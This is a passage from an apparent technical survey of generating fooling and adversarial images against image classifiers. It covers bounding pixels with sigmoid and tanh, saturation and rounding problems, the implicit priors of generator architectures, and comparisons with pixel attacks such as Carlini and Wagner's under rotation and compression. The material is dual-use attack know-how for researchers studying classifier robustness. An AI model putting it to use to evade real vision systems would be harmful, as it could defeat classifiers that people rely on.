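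As Kardan and Stanley say, their method needs no constrained optimisation, unlike the bounded L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues. But this benefit comes from the sigmoid, which a search over pixels can also use by adding one line of code. The generator is only slightly more convenient here, because a sigmoid is an ordinary output layer for a generator and even a beginner is likely to include it. Any real advantage over a bounded pixel search has to come from the layers before the sigmoid.

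The tanh form became common in pixel searches. Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2019) used it in one of their baseline attacks in *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior*. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) describes it while adapting Carlini and Wagner's attack to a newer kind of network layer.

The bound has to match the range that the classifier expects. For a range from $L$ to $U$, the general form is

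$$x = L + (U - L)\,\sigma(a)$$

Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, found that for Inception-v3 classifiers, one attack tool scales pixels to between −0.5 and 0.5, while the Keras library scales them to between −1 and 1. A plain tanh on the generator's output fits the second range. With the first, it would let the generator use pixel values up to twice as far from mid-grey as any image can contain.

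### Saturation

The slope of a sigmoid is $y(1-y)$, where $y$ is the pixel value. It is 0.25 at a raw output of 0, but only about 0.0025 at 6 or −6. A pixel near black or white therefore passes back very little gradient and changes little when its raw output changes. With plain gradient descent on the raw outputs, the change in a pixel's value is proportional to the square of the slope, so a pixel with a raw output of −6 changes about 10,000 times less per update than one at 0.

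The table shows how long a dark pixel takes to return to mid-grey when the classifier's gradient steadily pushes it brighter, assuming a learning rate of 0.1 and a constant gradient of −1 at the pixel.

| Starting raw output | Pixel value | Slope | Updates to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 113 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | about 630 |
| −6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | about 4,200 |
| −8 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | about 30,000 |

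At this rate, a pixel that starts at −8 can't recover within Kardan and Stanley's budget of 10,000 updates. The gradient stays above zero in exact arithmetic but can be too small to use. In 32-bit arithmetic it can vanish, because the computed sigmoid is exactly 1 for raw outputs above about 17. Carlini and Wagner say their change of variables smooths the clipped objective and stops pixels getting stuck at the extremes, which is a stronger claim than the arithmetic supports.

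Saturation is a problem when it happens before the search has determined what value a pixel should have, though it does no harm if the pixel should be black or white anyway. Premature saturation has two common causes.

Pixels can start saturated if the generator's initial weights are too large. Suppose a single-layer generator takes a seed of 784 values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If its initial weights have a standard deviation of 1, its raw outputs have a standard deviation of about 16, and roughly 71% of the pixels start saturated, with raw outputs above 6 or below −6. Reducing the standard deviation of the weights to 0.05 reduces that of the raw outputs to about 0.8, and almost no pixels start saturated.

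The other fault is a learning rate that is too high. With the 784-value seed, the first update of the two-pixel example would move each raw output by about 131, leaving every pixel black or white, and later updates could barely change them. Recording the share of raw outputs above 6 or below −6 during the first few updates reveals both faults.

Adam reduces the problem by rescaling its steps. If Adam acts directly on the raw outputs with a learning rate of 0.1 and the gradient keeps its direction, a pixel with a raw output of −6 reaches mid-grey in about 60 updates. Carlini and Wagner found that plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam produced solutions of the same quality, but Adam converged much faster. When Adam trains a generator, it rescales the gradient for each weight rather than each pixel, so saturated pixels can still change slowly if they share weights with unsaturated ones.

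A sigmoid also never quite reaches 0 or 1. This rarely matters for a generator, because any raw output above about 6.2 becomes pure white once the image is saved with 8 bits per pixel. But it is a problem for a search that starts from an existing image, since a pure black or white pixel would need an infinite raw output. Carlini and Wagner avoid this by using a scale slightly larger than ½, which lets pixel values go just outside the valid range.

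### Rounding to whole pixel levels

An 8-bit image file stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, but a generator's output can fall between these numbers. Saving the image rounds each pixel by up to 0.5, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Bu and colleagues measured how much this rounding affects adversarial examples. They ran 20 published attack and verification tools with default settings and counted the successes before and after rounding the images to whole levels. Rounding reduced the success rate of 14 tools. The figures below are for ImageNet classifiers, except those for the fast gradient sign method, which they ran on MNIST.

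| Tool | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 100% | 10% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| L-BFGS | 100% | 77% |
| Fast gradient sign | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| Basic iterative method | 100% | 100% |

The attacks that lost most to rounding are designed to find the smallest change that works, so their images end up just across the border between two classes. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner could sometimes change the label by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel, and rounding can undo much of a change that small. They repair rounded images by changing one pixel at a time, and report that this never failed. The 10% that Bu and colleagues measured may come from a default run without the repair.

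Fooling images should be more robust to rounding, because a confidence of 99% leaves a wide margin. With two classes, it means that one score exceeds the other by 4.6. Suppose that changing any one of 784 pixels from black to white changes this lead by 1, raising it for some pixels and lowering it for others. The rounding errors then mostly cancel, and the lead typically shifts by about 0.03. An image at exactly 99% might drop to 98.97%, which still fools the classifier but no longer meets the threshold. For a colour image with 150,528 values of the same sensitivity, the typical shift is 0.44, and the confidence might drop to 98.5%.

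A search that stops as soon as it passes the threshold can therefore report a success that the saved image doesn't reproduce. The remedy is to apply the threshold to the rounded image:

```
x = g(z; θ)                        # pixels between 0 and 1
x8 = round(255 * x) / 255          # the values an image file can store
if f(x8)[t] > c: return x8 and n   # success must survive rounding
loss = -log(f(x)[t])               # the gradient uses the unrounded image
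```

The loss has to use the unrounded image because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere and would block the gradient. If the rounded image fails the test, training continues until the margin is large enough for it to pass.

Searches over pixels can also take steps of whole levels. The fast gradient sign attack that Bu and colleagues tested changed each pixel by 0.3, or 76.5 levels. When they reduced this to 76 levels, rounding no longer affected the result. A generator has no equivalent setting, since an update to its weights can change every pixel by a different fraction of a level.

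### Bounding a change to an image

The same approach can limit how far a generator alters an existing image. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, trained a generator to produce a change $\delta$ for each image, computed from the raw output $a$ as

$$\delta = \varepsilon \tanh(a)$$

If the generator's last layer is a tanh multiplied by $\varepsilon$, its output can't change any pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. One implementation sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 for MNIST and about 0.03 for ImageNet. The slope of the scaled tanh at 0 is $\varepsilon$, so a smaller limit also makes the gradient smaller, and plain gradient descent may need a higher learning rate to compensate. *NAG* (2017) describes a generator with a similar last layer, a tanh multiplied by 10, trained against a frozen classifier.

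Limiting the change to an image doesn't keep its pixels within the valid range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a pixel at 0.95 could reach 1.15. To find one change that works on many images, *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) feeds a fixed pattern of uniform noise to a generator, much as Kardan and Stanley do. It scales the output down if it is too large, adds it to a real image, and then clips the sum to the valid range. Clipping again gives a zero gradient for any pixel that would have fallen outside that range.

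One sigmoid per pixel can enforce both limits without clipping. For an original pixel $x_i$, the allowed range runs from $L_i = \max(0, x_i - \varepsilon)$ to $U_i = \min(1, x_i + \varepsilon)$, and the new pixel is

$$x_i' = L_i + (U_i - L_i)\,\sigma(a_i)$$

For the pixel at 0.95, the range is 0.75 to 1. A raw output of 0 would set it to 0.875, so starting the search at the original image requires an initial raw output of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

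A limit of this kind can also keep the result of a fooling search looking like noise. Hein and colleagues started from blurred noise images and used projected gradient steps to look within 0.3 of each one for the image that gave the highest classifier confidence. The average confidence of their normally trained classifiers rose from 46.3% to 100.0% on MNIST and from 82.5% to 100.0% on CIFAR-10. The altered images shown in their paper still have no structure resembling a digit or an object.

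## How the generator's architecture shapes what it produces

Kardan and Stanley also claim that a suitable architecture gives the generated images useful properties without any extra term in the loss. Whether it does depends on how the generator's weights link its pixels. If one weight affects many pixels, an update meant to brighten one of them also changes the others, and some patterns appear much sooner than others. A preference for certain patterns that comes from the generator's structure rather than the loss is called an implicit prior.

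### From a change in the weights to a change in the image

A pixel search and a generator can pass their raw outputs through the same sigmoid, so any difference between them lies in how the raw outputs move. Let $\nabla L$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the raw outputs $a$. With plain gradient descent and learning rate $\eta$, a pixel search changes them by

$$\Delta a = -\eta \, \nabla L$$

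A generator changes its weights $\theta$ instead. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the raw outputs with respect to the weights, with one row per raw output and one column per weight. Backpropagation computes the weight gradient $J^T \nabla L$, so an update changes the weights by $-\eta J^T \nabla L$. For a small step, multiplying by $J$ gives the resulting change in the raw outputs:

$$\Delta a \approx -\eta \, J J^T \, \nabla L$$

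Training the generator therefore multiplies the pixel gradient $\nabla L$ by $JJ^T$, where the pixel search multiplies it by the identity matrix. The entry of $JJ^T$ for pixels $i$ and $j$ is the sum, over all weights, of the weight's effect on $i$ times its effect on $j$. It is zero if no weight affects both pixels. To first order, the loss changes by $-\eta \lVert J^T \nabla L \rVert^2$, which is never positive, so the matrix can't make a small step increase the loss. But the matrix can make the image change slowly in a direction that would lower the loss quickly.

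A generator with two output pixels and three weights shows the effect:

$$a_1 = \sqrt{0.8}\,u + \sqrt{0.2}\,v_1 \qquad a_2 = \sqrt{0.8}\,u + \sqrt{0.2}\,v_2 \qquad JJ^T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weight $u$ affects both pixels, while $v_1$ and $v_2$ affect one each. If the gradient points toward brightening both pixels equally, each moves 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 times as far as in a pixel search. If it points toward brightening one and darkening the other by the same amount, each moves only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 times as far. Shared brightness therefore changes nine times as fast as the difference between the pixels. These two patterns are the eigenvectors of $JJ^T$, with eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2.

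This generator can help or hinder a search, depending on the classifier. The two-pixel classifier used earlier rewards a bright first pixel and a dark second one. Starting from grey with a learning rate of 1, one update raises the target probability from 50% to 72.7% in a pixel search, but to only 55.0% with the coupled generator. If the classifier's score is instead $4y_1 + 4y_2 - 4$, which rewards brightness in both pixels, the pixel search again reaches 72.7%, while the generator reaches 84.4%.

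The difference in speed builds up over many updates. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*, give the formula for a generator that is linear in its weights and learns to copy a fixed target under a squared loss. After $\tau$ updates with learning rate $\eta$, the remaining error in a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is $(1 - \eta\lambda)^\tau$ times its original size. In the two-pixel case with a learning rate of 0.1, the error in shared brightness falls below 1% after 24 updates. At that point, 62% of the error in the difference between the pixels remains, and it takes 228 updates to fall below 1%. A fooling search has no target image, so this formula doesn't predict its result, but it does show which patterns a generator can build within a few updates.

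A tester can inspect the coupling in a real generator by setting the gradient to 1 at one raw output and 0 at all the others, then taking one small update. The image changes in proportion to one column of $JJ^T$. If only the corresponding pixel changes, the architecture adds no structure.

### A single fully connected layer

In a fully connected layer, each raw output has its own weights and bias. For a seed $z$,

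$$a_i = w_i \cdot z + b_i$$

The derivative of $a_i$ with respect to $w_i$ is $z$, its derivative with respect to $b_i$ is 1, and no other weight affects it. All the entries of $JJ^T$ off the diagonal are therefore zero, and every entry on it is $\lVert z \rVert^2 + 1$, the factor by which the seed rescaled the steps in the earlier worked example:

$$\Delta a_i = -\eta \, (\lVert z \rVert^2 + 1) \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}$$

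This equation is exact for steps of any size because the raw outputs are linear in the weights. Training the generator is the same as a pixel search on the raw outputs with a rescaled learning rate, so if both start from the same raw outputs, they produce the same image after every update. For an MNIST-sized seed and image, the layer has 615,440 weights and biases for 784 raw outputs, but the extra parameters don't steer the search toward any pattern.

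The same conclusion holds with Adam, which rescales each weight's update and so cancels the size of the seed value that the weight multiplies. Apart from the effect of the small constant Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero, training is equivalent to running Adam directly on the raw outputs with the learning rate multiplied by $\lvert z_1 \rvert + \dots + \lvert z_n \rvert + 1$. For 784 seed values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that factor is about 393.

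The generator in the 2016 experiment had a single fully connected layer, according to Kardan and Stanley's appendix. They had also tried generators with several layers, but the single layer worked fastest and still kept the pixels in range. Their experiment therefore tested a bounded pixel search written in a different form, not the claim that a convolutional generator gives its images natural properties.

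Adding more fully connected layers couples the pixels, because each weight in an early layer affects the whole image. But this coupling depends on the random starting weights, not on the pixels' positions. Shuffling the positions of the output pixels gives a generator that the same random draw was equally likely to produce. On average, such a generator is therefore no more biased toward a photograph than toward the same photograph with its pixels scrambled.

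### Convolution and upsampling

A convolutional layer slides a small filter across its input and uses the same weights at every position. Each weight therefore affects the whole output, so the pixels are coupled. With a noise seed, neighbouring pixels are not coupled more strongly than distant ones.

In a layer with one trainable filter, the entry of $JJ^T$ for pixels $i$ and $j$ is $q_i \cdot q_j$, plus 1 if there is a bias, where $q_i$ is the patch of the seed that the filter covers when it computes pixel $i$. Pixels are therefore coupled when their patches of the seed are similar. In random noise, a patch is no more similar to the patch one step to its right than to one on the far side of the image.

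Tachella, Tang and Davies (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Link Between CNN Denoisers and Non-Local Filters*, derived the same matrix, known as the neural tangent kernel, for deep convolutional networks. They found that in very wide networks without upsampling, given a noise seed, the coupling between any two different pixels is about a quarter of a pixel's coupling with itself. With 784 pixels, uniform brightness therefore changes about 262 times faster than any other pattern. All the other patterns, from a gentle gradient to pixel-level noise, change at the same speed. Convolution alone, trained by plain gradient descent on a noise seed, thus gives little reason to expect natural-looking images.

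Many image generators start from a small grid of values and upsample it in stages, either by copying each value into a block of pixels or by blending adjacent values (bilinear interpolation). This links neighbouring pixels, because changing one value on a coarse grid changes a whole patch of the final image, much as $u$ changes both pixels in the two-pixel generator. *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* (Chakrabarty and Maji, 2019) describes upsampling as a fixed smoothing filter. The filter's response weakens as a pattern gets finer, roughly in proportion to $1/k$ for copying and $1/k^2$ for blending, where $k$ is the spatial frequency (how many times the pattern repeats across the image).

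Heckel and Soltanolkotabi tested how much these fixed filters matter by fitting generators to an image and to pure noise. Generators that used only fixed smoothing filters fitted the image much faster than the noise. A conventional design with trainable filters fitted the image only slightly faster, and this difference disappeared when the network had many more weights than it needed. They also proved that for a wide two-layer generator with a fixed filter, the eigenvectors of $JJ^T$ are close to sine and cosine waves. For the usual smoothing filters, the eigenvalues fall quickly from low-frequency waves to high-frequency ones, and they fall faster when the filter is wider.

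### The deep image prior

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, showed how much structure an untrained convolutional generator can add. Like Kardan and Stanley, they fixed a noise seed and trained the generator's weights to produce a single image. Their usual generator was an hourglass-shaped convolutional network with two million weights, which shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again. In the basic experiment, no classifier was involved. The generator had to copy a target image $x_0$:

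$$\min_\theta \; \lVert g_\theta(z) - x_0 \rVert^2$$

The generator's loss fell much faster when the target was a natural image, with or without added noise, than when it was white noise or the same natural image with its pixels randomly rearranged. The rearranged image has the same pixel values as the original, so the difference in speed between these two must come from how the values are arranged.

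The effect lets the generator repair a damaged image without training on any others. When the target is a noisy photograph, the generator reproduces the photograph before the noise, so stopping at the right time gives a cleaner image than the target. For example, when the target was a heavily compressed JPEG, the output after 2,400 updates lacked most of the blocks and halos that compression causes, but the output after 50,000 updates contained them.

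In an experiment close to a fooling search, Ulyanov and colleagues fed the untrained generator's output into AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier whose weights they kept fixed. They trained the generator until its output produced the same values in a chosen AlexNet layer as a real photograph did. A direct search over pixels can match these values with an unrecognisable image. The usual remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, but for the deeper layers this still left noisy images, while the generator's images were often recognisable. This shows that a convolutional prior can still shape the output when the gradients come through a frozen classifier. But thousands of values from a photograph specify an image far more closely than a class label does, so a search for a label alone may produce a much less recognisable image.

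### Slow patterns before fast ones

Natural images consist mostly of low spatial frequencies, meaning broad areas that change gradually, whereas white noise contains all frequencies equally. A generator that builds low-frequency patterns first will therefore fit a photograph before it fits noise.

Chakrabarty and Maji tested this explanation on a one-dimensional signal made of two sine waves, one with 5 cycles and one with 50. A convolutional generator matched the slow wave after 45 updates and the fast one after 151. When they replaced the convolutional layers with fully connected ones, the errors in both waves fell at the same rate, whatever the depth or width of the network. They then compared four generators at removing noise from nine photographs, recording the best image each produced during training. The scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, and an increase of 10 decibels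 means the squared error is ten times smaller.

| Generator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Convolutional, from a noise seed | 27.47 |
| Fully connected, 128 units per layer | 20.54 |
| Fully connected, 2,048 units per layer | 19.17 |
| Fully connected, from pixel coordinates to brightness | 27.58 |

The fully connected generators with a noise seed did much worse, and making them larger didn't help. The network in the last row takes a pixel's position and returns its brightness, so it can produce smooth images without convolution.

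A convolutional generator's preference for slow waves also depends on its size. In the two-wave experiment, extra layers widened the gap between the slow and the fast wave, but extra channels (filters) per layer narrowed it. With 1,280 channels per layer, the generator usually fitted the fast wave first.

In *On Measuring and Controlling the Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, Shi, Mettes and colleagues (2021) measured the same bias in photographs. They divided each image's frequencies into five bands and, during training, compared each band's strength in the generator's output with its strength in the target. Ulyanov and colleagues' network and several later variants learned the lower bands faster and more accurately. The restored image's quality peaked and then declined once the network had fitted too much high-frequency noise.

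Smooth images are not necessarily realistic, though. An untrained generator contains no information about lions or digits, and a blurred blob has as much low-frequency content as a photograph. If a classifier labels such a blob a lion with 99% confidence, the blob is a fooling input, and a convolutional generator may find it sooner than a pixel search would.

### Order and exclusion

The deep image prior mainly determines what a generator produces first, and it may exclude very little. Ulyanov and colleagues found that their generator could eventually fit almost any image, including white noise. The two-pixel generator can also produce any pair of raw outputs with a suitable choice of $u$, $v_1$ and $v_2$, even if the difference between them changes slowly during training.

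For this reason the prior fails when the unwanted part of an image is smooth. Chakrabarty and Maji added low-frequency noise to photographs with fine natural detail. The generator never produced the clean photograph. After 20 updates it had fitted the noise but not the detail, and after 500 it had fitted both.

Researchers can train a generator from scratch to copy an adversarial example, in the hope of recovering the original image. In *Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021) report that the classifier labels the copies correctly at one stage of training. If training continues, the generator also reproduces the small misleading changes, and the classifier gets the image wrong again. Ding and colleagues therefore track when the label changes and build the repaired image from copies near those points.

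A fooling search stops once the classifier's confidence reaches a set threshold. If a smooth pattern is enough to reach that threshold, the generator will probably find one before it has built much fine detail. If the classifier's confidence in smooth patterns stays below the threshold, the search continues and finer patterns have time to appear. The same generator can therefore produce smooth images for one classifier and noisy ones for another. Raising the update budget also lets the search reach images that the generator needs more updates to produce.

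A generator can exclude noise if it has too few weights to produce every image. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi compared two versions of the deep decoder, a simple generator made of fixed upsampling filters and trainable mixtures of channels. For colour photographs of 512 by 512 pixels, which contain 786,432 pixel values, the smaller version had about 82,000 weights. It removed noise well without early stopping, scoring 27.84 decibels. The larger version had about 1.3 million weights, enough to reproduce noise, and scored 28.08 decibels with early stopping. Shi and colleagues instead limited how strongly each layer can amplify changes in its input. With that limit and a matching change to batch normalisation, image quality no longer declined late in training.

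When its architecture limits a generator to certain kinds of input, a failed search may mean that the classifier has no fooling inputs of those kinds, but it may still have many others.

### How the optimiser changes the prior

The formula with $JJ^T$ assumes plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each weight's step, which changes the matrix to $JHJ^T$, where $H$ is a diagonal matrix of the scaling factors. These factors depend on past gradients, so the coupling between pixels changes during training.

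This makes a large difference for generators with shared weights. Tachella and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional generator to remove noise from nine colour photographs, using either random noise or the noisy photograph as the seed.

| Average score in decibels | Noise seed, gradient descent | Noise seed, Adam | Photograph as seed, gradient descent | Photograph as seed, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
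| Plain convolutional network | 15.2 | 19.6 | 27.5 | 27.4 |
| U-Net | 16.5 | 28.3 | 27.1 | 28.1 |
| Autoencoder | 15.0 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 29.3 |

The autoencoder shrinks and then enlarges its input, and the U-Net also has connections that skip the narrow middle. With a noise seed and plain gradient descent, all three networks did badly. Upsampling gave the autoencoder and the U-Net a crude bias toward smooth images, which blurred edges and fine detail. Switching to Adam improved the U-Net's score by 11.8 decibels, which means its squared error fell to about one-fifteenth.

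Plain gradient descent worked almost as well as Adam when the photograph was the seed. Similar parts of the photograph have similar patches in that seed, so the generator couples them from the start. With a noise seed, the starting matrix contains no information about the photograph, and Adam has to adapt the coupling during training.

Tachella and colleagues disagree with Heckel and Soltanolkotabi about why the deep image prior works. They accept that upsampling favours smooth images, but argue that smoothness alone can't explain such good results. The disagreement matters less for fooling than for restoring photographs, since a fooling image doesn't need accurate edges. But a tester who reports only the architecture leaves out part of the prior, because the seed and the optimiser can change the result as much as the choice between a plain convolutional network and a U-Net.

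### Coordinate networks and symmetry

Nguyen and colleagues evolved some of their fooling images using compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs). A CPPN takes a pixel's coordinates, often along with its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it at every pixel produces the whole image.

The units of a CPPN can use different functions, and each function adds its own kind of regularity. A small example, with $x$ and $y$ running from −1 to 1, is

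$$\text{brightness}(x, y) = \sigma\big(w_1 e^{-x^2} + w_2 \sin(12y) + w_3\big)$$

The bell-shaped term $e^{-x^2}$ is the same at $x$ and $-x$, so the left half of the image mirrors the right half. The sine term repeats about four times from top to bottom and produces stripes. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ control the strength of the bell-shaped term and the stripes, but no choice of weights breaks the mirror symmetry.

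The matrix $JJ^T$ leads to the same conclusion. A pixel and its mirror image respond identically to every weight, so the entry coupling them equals each pixel's diagonal entry. In the two-pixel matrix, this would replace 0.8 with 1. The eigenvalue for shared brightness would become 2 and the eigenvalue for the difference 0, so the difference could never change. This CPPN therefore cannot produce asymmetrical images, whereas the earlier generator only takes longer to produce them. Adding a term such as $w_4 x$ would make asymmetrical images possible.

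Nguyen and colleagues evolved their CPPNs without using gradients, so $JJ^T$ doesn't describe how those networks changed. Evolution can also add units and connections, which lets a simple pattern become more complicated. But a random change to a shared weight alters many pixels together, and symmetry and repetition survive most such changes.

The coordinate network in Chakrabarty and Maji's comparison closely resembles a CPPN. It has ten fully connected layers, uses only ReLU units, and learns by gradient descent. It lacks a CPPN's bell-curve and sine functions, so it has no built-in symmetry, but it is strongly biased towards smooth images. In one test, the convolutional generator began to reproduce the noise after 500 updates, while the coordinate network took 50,000 to produce even a blurred version of it.

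### Pretrained generators and objects

A generator already trained on photographs favours images of objects. Nguyen and colleagues' 2016 method searches over the code of such a generator, and the same derivation applies if $J$ contains the derivatives of the image with respect to the code.

Since the code is short, this $J$ has few columns, and $JJ^T$ has at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as the code has numbers. If a code of 1,000 numbers controls a colour image with 150,528 pixel values, a small step in the code can change the image in at most 1,000 independent directions out of 150,528. Training on photographs makes the available changes meaningful, such as changes in an object's shape or colour. An untrained generator with an equally short code would be just as restricted, but would produce meaningless patterns.

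A learned prior also reflects the data and task the network learned from. In their AlexNet experiment, Ulyanov and colleagues compared their untrained generator with a network trained to reconstruct photographs from AlexNet's activations. For the deeper layers, the trained network tended to return an average of many plausible images, and they found its results less informative than the untrained generator's.

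In a fooling test, using a pretrained generator to search for images that the classifier labels "lion" may produce a picture of a lion, which the classifier has labelled correctly. If the search produces a convincing picture of something else, the result is an ordinary misclassification.

### Structure without a generator network

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained structured images without any generator network. They write the image as a sum of grids of different sizes, from 1 by 1 up to 224 by 224. Each grid $P_r$ has its own adjustable values, and the program enlarges all of them to full size before adding them:

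$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_r \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

The tanh keeps every pixel in range, as in Carlini and Wagner's pixel search. The expression inside the brackets differs from theirs because a single value on a coarse grid can change thousands of pixels. The two-pixel generator is a small version of this design, with $u$ as a 1-by-1 grid and $v_1$ and $v_2$ as the finest grid.

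If $R_r$ is the matrix that enlarges grid $r$, the coupling matrix is the sum of $R_r R_r^T$ over all the grids. The finest grid contributes the identity matrix, which by itself would give ordinary pixel search. The 1-by-1 grid contributes 1 for every pair of pixels in the same colour channel. With only these two grids, the uniform brightness of a channel would change 50,177 times as fast as any other pattern. The grids in between speed up patterns of intermediate size. The finest grid can represent any image by itself, so this method excludes no images either.

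Fort and Whitaker used CLIP, a family of models that convert an image and a matching description into similar lists of numbers. The program adjusted the grids with 100 steps of gradient descent to bring the image's list closer to that of a written description. At each step it averaged the gradient over 32 copies of the image, each with added noise and a shift of up to 56 pixels. In the main experiments it also averaged over three CLIP models.

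In a visual comparison of the method with simpler versions, direct pixel search produced noise-like patterns. Adding shifts, noise and several models gave some structure but no coherent picture, while the full method produced a recognisable one. Reportedly, neither the grids nor the shifts and noise are enough on their own, although a single CLIP model is. The images also had a frequency distribution typical of photographs, with power falling roughly as the square of the frequency.

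These results support the general idea behind Kardan and Stanley's claim, since the way a search represents an image can change what it finds. But the representation doesn't have to be a neural network, and here it also needed the shifts and noise, which favour images that keep their meaning when they move. Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why the combination works so well. The coupling matrix explains why broad patterns appear first, but not why they form a volcano rather than a smooth grey blob. The information needed to form a volcano presumably comes from CLIP, so the same grids in front of an MNIST classifier might produce only smooth fooling images.

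## Comparison with direct search over pixels

A single-layer generator searches the same way a bounded pixel search does, so comparing a generator with pixel search is informative only if the generator's weights link different pixels. The closest published test that uses gradients is on adversarial examples rather than fooling inputs.

### Altered photographs under distortion

Gittings and colleagues trained a new convolutional generator for each photograph they attacked. The generator turned a fixed array of uniform noise $z$ into an altered copy of the photograph $x$, and training minimised

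$$\min_\theta \; J(f(g_\theta(z)), t) + \lambda \lVert g_\theta(z) - x \rVert^2$$

The loss $J$ is the squared distance between the classifier's probabilities and the one-hot target. The second term, with $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, keeps the output close to the photograph. Without that term, the method would be Kardan and Stanley's search with a convolutional generator in place of their single layer.

One experiment compared the generator with six attacks that change pixels directly, using 1,000 photographs and two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-19 and Inception-v3. Two of the six were versions of an iterated fast gradient sign attack, one making the smallest change that worked and the other a large change of 0.1 per pixel. The others were L-BFGS, DeepFool, a saliency-map attack that alters a few influential pixels at a time, and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the tanh change of variables.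 Every attack except DeepFool aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, but any wrong label counted as a success.

The table shows the share of photographs that VGG-19 misclassified, before and after distortion, and the time each attack took per image.

| Attack | No distortion | Rotation up to 0.1° | Rotation up to 0.5° | Scaling up to 0.5% | JPEG, 80% quality | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
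| Generator | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 4.49 |
| Gradient sign, large change | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Gradient sign, small change | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| L-BFGS | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 2.88 |
| Saliency map | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1.87 |
| DeepFool | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.02 |

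On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a rotation of 0.1 degrees moves even the corners by less than a third of a pixel. It still undid almost two thirds of the successes of Carlini and Wagner's method, but only 3% of the generator's. The results on Inception-v3 were similar. The generator's success rate fell from 93% to 91% after small rotations and to 71% after JPEG compression, while the rate for Carlini and Wagner's method fell from 99% to 34% and 7%, respectively.

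The comparison is biased towards the generator because none of the six pixel attacks included rotation, scaling or compression in its loss. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that works, so its images are vulnerable to slight resampling as well as to rounding. The generator's loss instead kept rewarding a higher target probability after the label had changed, and the generator's changes were easier to see.

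Gittings and colleagues measured visibility by showing people an original photograph with two altered versions and asking which was closer to the original. They collected five judgements for each of 100 photographs. People found the generator's changes more visible than those of Carlini and Wagner's attack in 78% of judgements and less visible in 17%. They found the generator's changes less visible than those of the large gradient sign attack in 76%. On VGG-19, the large gradient sign attack was at least as robust as the generator under every distortion and took about a second per image. The generator therefore falls between these two attacks in both robustness and visibility, so its robustness may come partly from making larger changes rather than from its architecture.

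DeepFool is an exception to this pattern. It was almost as robust as the generator after small rotations and JPEG compression, and it also took about a second. People found its changes less visible than the generator's in 59% of judgements and more visible in 4%. But DeepFool could use whichever wrong class was easiest to reach, whereas the generator had to reach a randomly chosen one.

A pixel attack designed for distortion already existed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put the distortions into the objective:

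$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim T}\big[\ln p_t(r(x')) - \lambda \, d(r(x'), r(x))\big]$$

Here $r$ is a distortion drawn at random from a chosen set $T$, and $d$ measures the difference in colour between the distorted copies of the altered and original photographs. Each update draws new distortions, follows the average gradient and clips the pixels to the valid range. Athalye and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and combined rotation, scaling, translation, changes in brightness and added noise. Inception-v3 gave the altered photographs the chosen wrong label under 96.4% of the distortions on average. This test is stricter than the one Gittings and colleagues used, because other wrong labels don't count as successes.

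The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the distortions and the size of the changes differ. But they show that a pixel search can produce robust images if its objective includes robustness. Training a generator on the same averaged objective would show whether its architecture adds any further robustness.

Gittings and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison with adversarial stickers, which are patches that change a photograph's label when pasted onto it. They dropped the reconstruction term from the loss and trained the generator to fill the patch, using 999 training photographs for each target class. They then pasted the patch at random places on other photographs. Averaged over ten target classes, their stickers did about as well as those from an earlier method that optimises the patch's pixels directly, so the generator showed no clear advantage. This experiment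 is more like a fooling search than the main one is, because nothing in the loss ties the patch to an existing image.

### Fooling images evolved from scratch

Nguyen and colleagues compared structured and unstructured fooling images in 2015, using evolution instead of gradients. Their program kept the best image found so far for each class. At each step it copied one of these images, mutated the copy and ran the classifier on it. If the copy scored higher than the best image for any class, it replaced that image.

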